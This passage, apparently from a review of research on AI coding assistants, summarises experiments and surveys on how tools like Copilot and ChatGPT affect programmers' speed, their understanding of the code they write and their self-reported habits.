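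The students who understood more went from writing code to looking it over 4.7 times as often as the others. As with the Trio habits, this may be a cause of their better understanding or a result of it.

### Explaining code written with AI

A developer who can't explain their own code will have trouble fixing it or defending it in a review. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, an experiment published in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested how well participants could answer questions about code they had just written. They call this ability "code ownership", though the term usually means long-term responsibility for a piece of software, which a single session can't measure.

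The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one task with AI and one without, in random order, and had up to 75 minutes per task. For the AI task, they had Copilot in the editor and could also use ChatGPT or anything else, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of completion. In both conditions, the editor had its usual Java and Python extensions, which normally provide name completion.

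After each task, a language model wrote questions about the participant's code, such as where the program checks that a number is in range. The researchers threw out trivial or unclear questions. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code but had no other help.

| Median | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the task, out of 100 | 84 | 35 |
| Questions answered correctly | 87.5% | 100% |
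| Time on the task | 43 min | 63 min |
| Time answering questions | 14 min | 11 min |

The gain in completeness is large and held up in every check, while the loss in understanding is smaller and less certain. After adjusting for the task, experience and other differences, the researchers estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11. When they used only each person's first task, this loss was barely significant (*p* = 0.047) and neither difference in time held up.

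Some of the loss may have occurred because people with AI had to explain harder code. Without AI, the typical participant finished about a third of the task, presumably the parts they understood best, and answered questions only about those. The analysis adjusted for the length of the code, but not for how hard each question was. People with AI could probably explain more working code, even though they understood a smaller share of it.

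The average also covers big differences between tasks. Undergraduates scored almost the same with AI (a median of 87%) as without it (88%), but master's students fell from 100% without AI to 67% with it. Nearly all the master's students had a task that involved writing a set of tests from scratch. AI helped most on this task, raising median completeness from 42.5 to 100, but the average share of correct answers was 55% with AI and 93% without. Understanding fell most where the tools contributed most, as one would expect if people learn their code by writing it.

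### What programmers say about these tools

Surveys of working programmers are far more positive than these experiments. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) surveyed 131 software professionals in 14 countries. When asked how effective language models were at improving their coding efficiency, 88% chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, and nobody chose the lowest.

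But the researchers recruited only people with experience of these tools, which excluded anyone who had refused to try them. People who had tried them and given up had little reason to take part. The survey also covers much more than completion. ChatGPT was the most common tool (88% had used it), while 57% had used Copilot.

The answers are more useful on motives and habits. Respondents valued speed, less mental effort and help with learning. They worried about wrong answers and about models that lacked context from the rest of the program. Most said they modified generated code, asked for explanations or used the model for ideas while writing the code themselves, and only a minority said they pasted generated code in directly. These answers show that people know they ought to check the code, but testing whether they check well enough requires planting mistakes for them to find.

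Some students worry about their own reliance on Copilot. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) describes an introductory course that taught programming with Copilot. In open comments halfway through the course, 11.5% of students said Copilot helped them learn or understand the material, while others felt they depended on it too much. In the Minesweeper study, one student feared that Copilot would become "my crutch" and that they would stop paying attention in class.

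People can also report annoyance reliably, because nobody else is better placed to know. Two students in *The Widening Gap* show how differently people can experience the same tool. One said that Copilot had sped up the work but was distracting, and that they didn't use it when programming alone. The other, the student who finished in five minutes, liked it because it supplied much of the structure and left less to worry about.

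The children who learned with Codex said they were more eager to continue programming than those who learned without it (*p* = 0.025), which could matter more in the long run than a few points on a test.

For professionals, the choice to use AI can be deliberate. Goedecke writes that engineers are paid to deliver working software rather than to learn about it. He argues that if AI makes them much faster, avoiding it makes them worse at their jobs, even if they would learn more without it. He suggests that engineers may one day have to set aside a fifth of their time to study their own code. His argument is mainly about agents, and it depends on a large gain in speed. He can't establish that gain from experience alone, since the developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI when they were slower.

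Self-reports about learning are harder to judge. In the Trio trial, people with AI said they had learned less, and their quiz results supported this. Some admitted they had been lazy. But several students in *The Widening Gap* copied ChatGPT's solution and then described it as a tutor or a way to confirm their own ideas.

Even programmers' reports of whether they used a tool can be wrong. When Prather and colleagues asked one student in that class about Copilot, the student said, "I didn't use it, I try not to." The recording shows the student typing out about five of Copilot's suggestions, character for character.
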